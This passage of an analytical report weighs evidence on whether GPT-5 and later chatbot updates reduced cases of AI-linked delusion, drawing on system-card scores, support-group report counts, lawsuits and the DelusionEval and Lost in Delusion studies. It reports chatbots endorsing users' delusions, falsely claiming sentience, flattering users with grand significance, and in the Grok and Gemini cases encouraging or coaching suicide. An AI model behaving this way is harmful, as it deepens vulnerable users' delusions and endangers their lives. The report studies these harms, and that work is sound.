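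If the two figures are combined, for every 100 undesired replies from GPT-4o, the August GPT-5 would give 174 and the October GPT-5 would give 61. This doesn't show that the August GPT-5 was worse than GPT-4o, because the 65% comes from live conversations and the 39% from deliberately hard ones. But neither figure is evidence that the August GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o, and the Princeton researchers' comparison with earlier tests also suggested that GPT-5 had behaved badly in August.

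Some evidence suggests an earlier improvement. The New York Times reporters describe the August GPT-5 as less validating than GPT-4o and more likely to push back against delusions. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) reports that a patient at the University of California, San Francisco, told her psychiatrists that GPT-5 was "much harder to manipulate". She also relapsed after she stopped taking antipsychotics, resumed prescription stimulants and kept using chatbots heavily, so the model was only one of several influences on her.

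In October, psychiatrists at Stanford and the nonprofit Common Sense Media found that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. But it still missed harmful patterns that developed over many exchanges, as most delusional spirals do.

OpenAI also built automated tests for signs of delusion, psychosis or mania and for emotional dependence on ChatGPT. The scores below come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025). A score of 1 would mean every reply was acceptable. The "Thinking" models reason at length before they answer.

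| Model | Mental health | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Instant, August 15 | 0.251 | 0.688 |
| GPT-5 Instant, October 3 | 0.944 | 0.986 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant, November | 0.883 | 0.945 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 0.466 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking, November | 0.684 | 0.785 |

The jump in October is large, but the tests exaggerate it. OpenAI built them around conversations that its existing models had handled badly, so the August version was bound to score poorly. The tests were also unstable, since OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published 16 days earlier, gives the same August model 0.507 for emotional reliance instead of 0.688.

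Some of the improvement may not have lasted. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, warned staff that the safer model was not connecting with users, and OpenAI aimed to raise daily use by 5% by the end of the year. GPT-5.1 Instant, which OpenAI designed to be more conversational, scored slightly lower than the October version on both tests. But early measurements from real use suggested a slight improvement on mental health, with low statistical confidence.

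If better replies prevent delusions, a fall in cases may have begun in October rather than August. A comparison of the months just before and after August 7 might not show it.

### Reports after August 2025

The Human Line Project's total has kept rising, but it is cumulative and cannot fall. Project Liberty's *When chatbots fuel delusions* gives an early count of 59 cases. The group had more than 240 by the end of November 2025 and 376 by mid-April 2026, according to the Observer. CBS News later reported that the group's founder had heard from more than 400 people, and Tech Policy Press' *We Need to Know More About How AI Is Affecting Mental Health* puts the number of stories at almost 450.

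The rate of new reports is more useful. Between the end of November and mid-April, the total grew by about 136 in 137 days, or about one a day. In August 2025, Etienne Brisson had described a similar rate of almost one a day. If these counts are comparable, reports had not slowed eight months after the switch.

Many of those reports could describe older cases, because people take months to come forward. Suppose that 100 people became deluded every month until July 2025 and nobody did afterwards. With the reporting delays invented earlier for the survey model, reports would fall slowly, from 95 in August to 63 in December, 33 in February and 15 in April. From December to mid-April, they would average about 40% of the August rate.

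The actual rate shows no such drop, which suggests that new cases continued. The absence of a drop is weaker evidence against a partial fall in cases. If new cases had halved in August, reports from December to mid-April would still have averaged about 70% of the August rate, and growing awareness of the support group could easily have raised reports enough to hide that decline.

Onset dates would show whether cases fell, but few exist for the months after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o. The survey that Morrin and colleagues analysed contains few late onsets, but that would be true even if cases hadn't fallen, because recent cases are less likely to have been reported by the time a survey closes (right truncation). The survey also closed 11 days before OpenAI retired GPT-4o. The Vanderbilt study's published totals don't separate the eight months after GPT-5 arrived from earlier months.

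Court cases are also a poor measure of timing. The Observer found at least 26 lawsuits and reported cases of death or serious psychiatric harm involving OpenAI, Google and Character.AI, and linked 12 ongoing lawsuits to GPT-4o. Families may sue many months after a death or breakdown, so a lawsuit filed in 2026 may concern a crisis that began in 2025 or earlier. No published tally appears to sort the cases by when the events happened.

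The closest thing to a report that cases fell is an impression in The Observer. In a passage on the views of the psychiatrist Thomas Pollak and other experts, it reported that the most extreme effects "appeared to ease" after OpenAI changed ChatGPT but did not disappear. The article gave no numbers. Pollak is also one of the researchers who worked on the Human Line Project reports, so his view may not be independent of them.

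The evidence therefore doesn't show whether new cases fell, levelled off or rose. It fits a moderate fall or a levelling off better than an end to new cases.

### Cases on Grok and Gemini

Some people developed delusions while using other companies' chatbots, which OpenAI's updates could not have changed. The Observer describes Jim, a 51-year-old sign-maker in the west of England, who started using Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to look for ways to earn money from home. Within days he was talking to it for hours at a time about subjects including God and quantum mechanics. In spring 2025 he became convinced that it was alive.

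Jim stopped sleeping and saw lines of code in front of his eyes. In April he damaged a neighbour's property, hoping to force a medical assessment, and the authorities detained him in a psychiatric facility the same day. He had a history of trauma and drug use but had never been psychotic before. His doctors now attribute the episode to his heavy chatbot use, though they took months to make the connection.

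Jim became ill in the same month that OpenAI introduced cross-chat memory and the April 25 update to GPT-4o. If a ChatGPT user had become ill on the same dates, the case would have looked like good evidence that OpenAI's changes were harmful. One case can't show how often such coincidences occur, but it is a reason to be cautious about linking individual ChatGPT cases to updates because their dates match.

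The father of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, sued Google in February 2026. He alleges that Gemini drew his son into an elaborate delusional world and coached him through suicide. The Human Line Project's reports include five about Grok and 126 about ChatGPT.

These cases weaken the idea that something unique to GPT-4o was to blame. They are compatible with a broader explanation, that any chatbot that readily endorses false beliefs can lead some users into escalating delusions. Grok and Gemini both did badly when researchers gave them a long delusional conversation. The Observer reports that when the simulated user raised suicide, Grok described death as a kind of liberation, and that four out of five repeated runs produced similarly encouraging replies.

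### What DelusionEval found in newer models

If the broader model effect is real, ChatGPT should have become less dangerous, but other chatbots would not necessarily have done so. DelusionEval, an August 2026 study by Moore and colleagues, provides the best comparison. It replayed real chats from 18 people who had reported harm. The study made 677 test histories from 589 excerpts, because some excerpts tested more than one behaviour.

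The table shows how often four of the 16 behaviours occurred, as a percentage of the replies judged for each. The first three are harmful and the last is protective, so a higher percentage is better only for the last.

| Model | Endorsed a delusion | Misrepresented itself as sentient | Attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas | Discouraged self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original replies | 85.4 | 81.1 | 81.8 | 28.0 |
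| GPT-4 Turbo | 18.5 | 18.1 | 23.6 | 16.6 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 36.7 | 45.4 | 45.1 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 32.1 | 40.8 | 38.6 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2 | 13.9 | 6.7 | 70.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.2 | 9.7 | 2.1 | 69.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 4.0 | 13.9 | 3.2 | 63.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.9 | 24.2 | 18.5 | 52.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.2 | 32.6 | 29.6 | 28.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3 | 27.3 | 22.3 | 47.4 |
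| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 47.7 | 48.9 | 45.3 | 20.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.8 | 56.3 | 54.5 | 25.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 61.9 | 57.1 | 49.6 | 33.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1 | 50.2 | 33.3 | 37.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3 | 66.2 | 49.1 | 37.4 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 19.4 | 26.7 | 24.5 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.0 | 10.9 | 10.5 | 5.7 |

Moore and colleagues correctly conclude that every model still shows some of the behaviours and that newer models are not consistently better, but the differences between companies are large. GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026, endorsed a delusion in about one reply in 80, while GPT-4o did so in more than one in three. Most of the behaviours that remained in GPT-5.4 were milder, such as praise and talk of metaphysical themes. Grok 4.20 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite endorsed delusions far more often than GPT-4o did.

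A model that rarely endorses delusions can still be unsafe. Qwen3.5-9B, a small Chinese model, endorsed few delusions but discouraged self-harm in only 5.7% of the relevant replies. GPT-5.4's rate of delusional behaviour also rose by about four percentage points for every 100 earlier messages in a conversation.

Several limits could bias the test in either direction. GPT-4o wrote most of the earlier replies in these histories, and a new model might imitate them even if it would never have written similar replies on its own. The researchers also replaced real names with invented ones, which may have helped some models recognize that they were being tested. The grader, GPT-5.1, matched human judgements about 80% of the time at the study's cutoffs.

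Simulated conversations also suggest that OpenAI's newer models are much safer. In *Lost in Delusion* (2026), Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues had a language model play 30 fictional users, each of whom talked to six chatbots for 16 turns. When the user was delusional, GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the delusion to some degree in fewer than 5% of replies, compared with 41% for Llama-3.3-70B and 53% to 61% for three smaller models that anyone can download.

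DelusionEval did not include any version of GPT-5 from 2025, so it can't show what changed in August or October of that year. But its results make 2026 a better test than the original switch of whether the model drives these cases. If the chatbot's endorsement of delusions drives them, new cases per ChatGPT user should have fallen sharply by spring 2026, while new cases per user on Grok and Gemini should not have. Nobody appears to have published onset dates by chatbot for that period.
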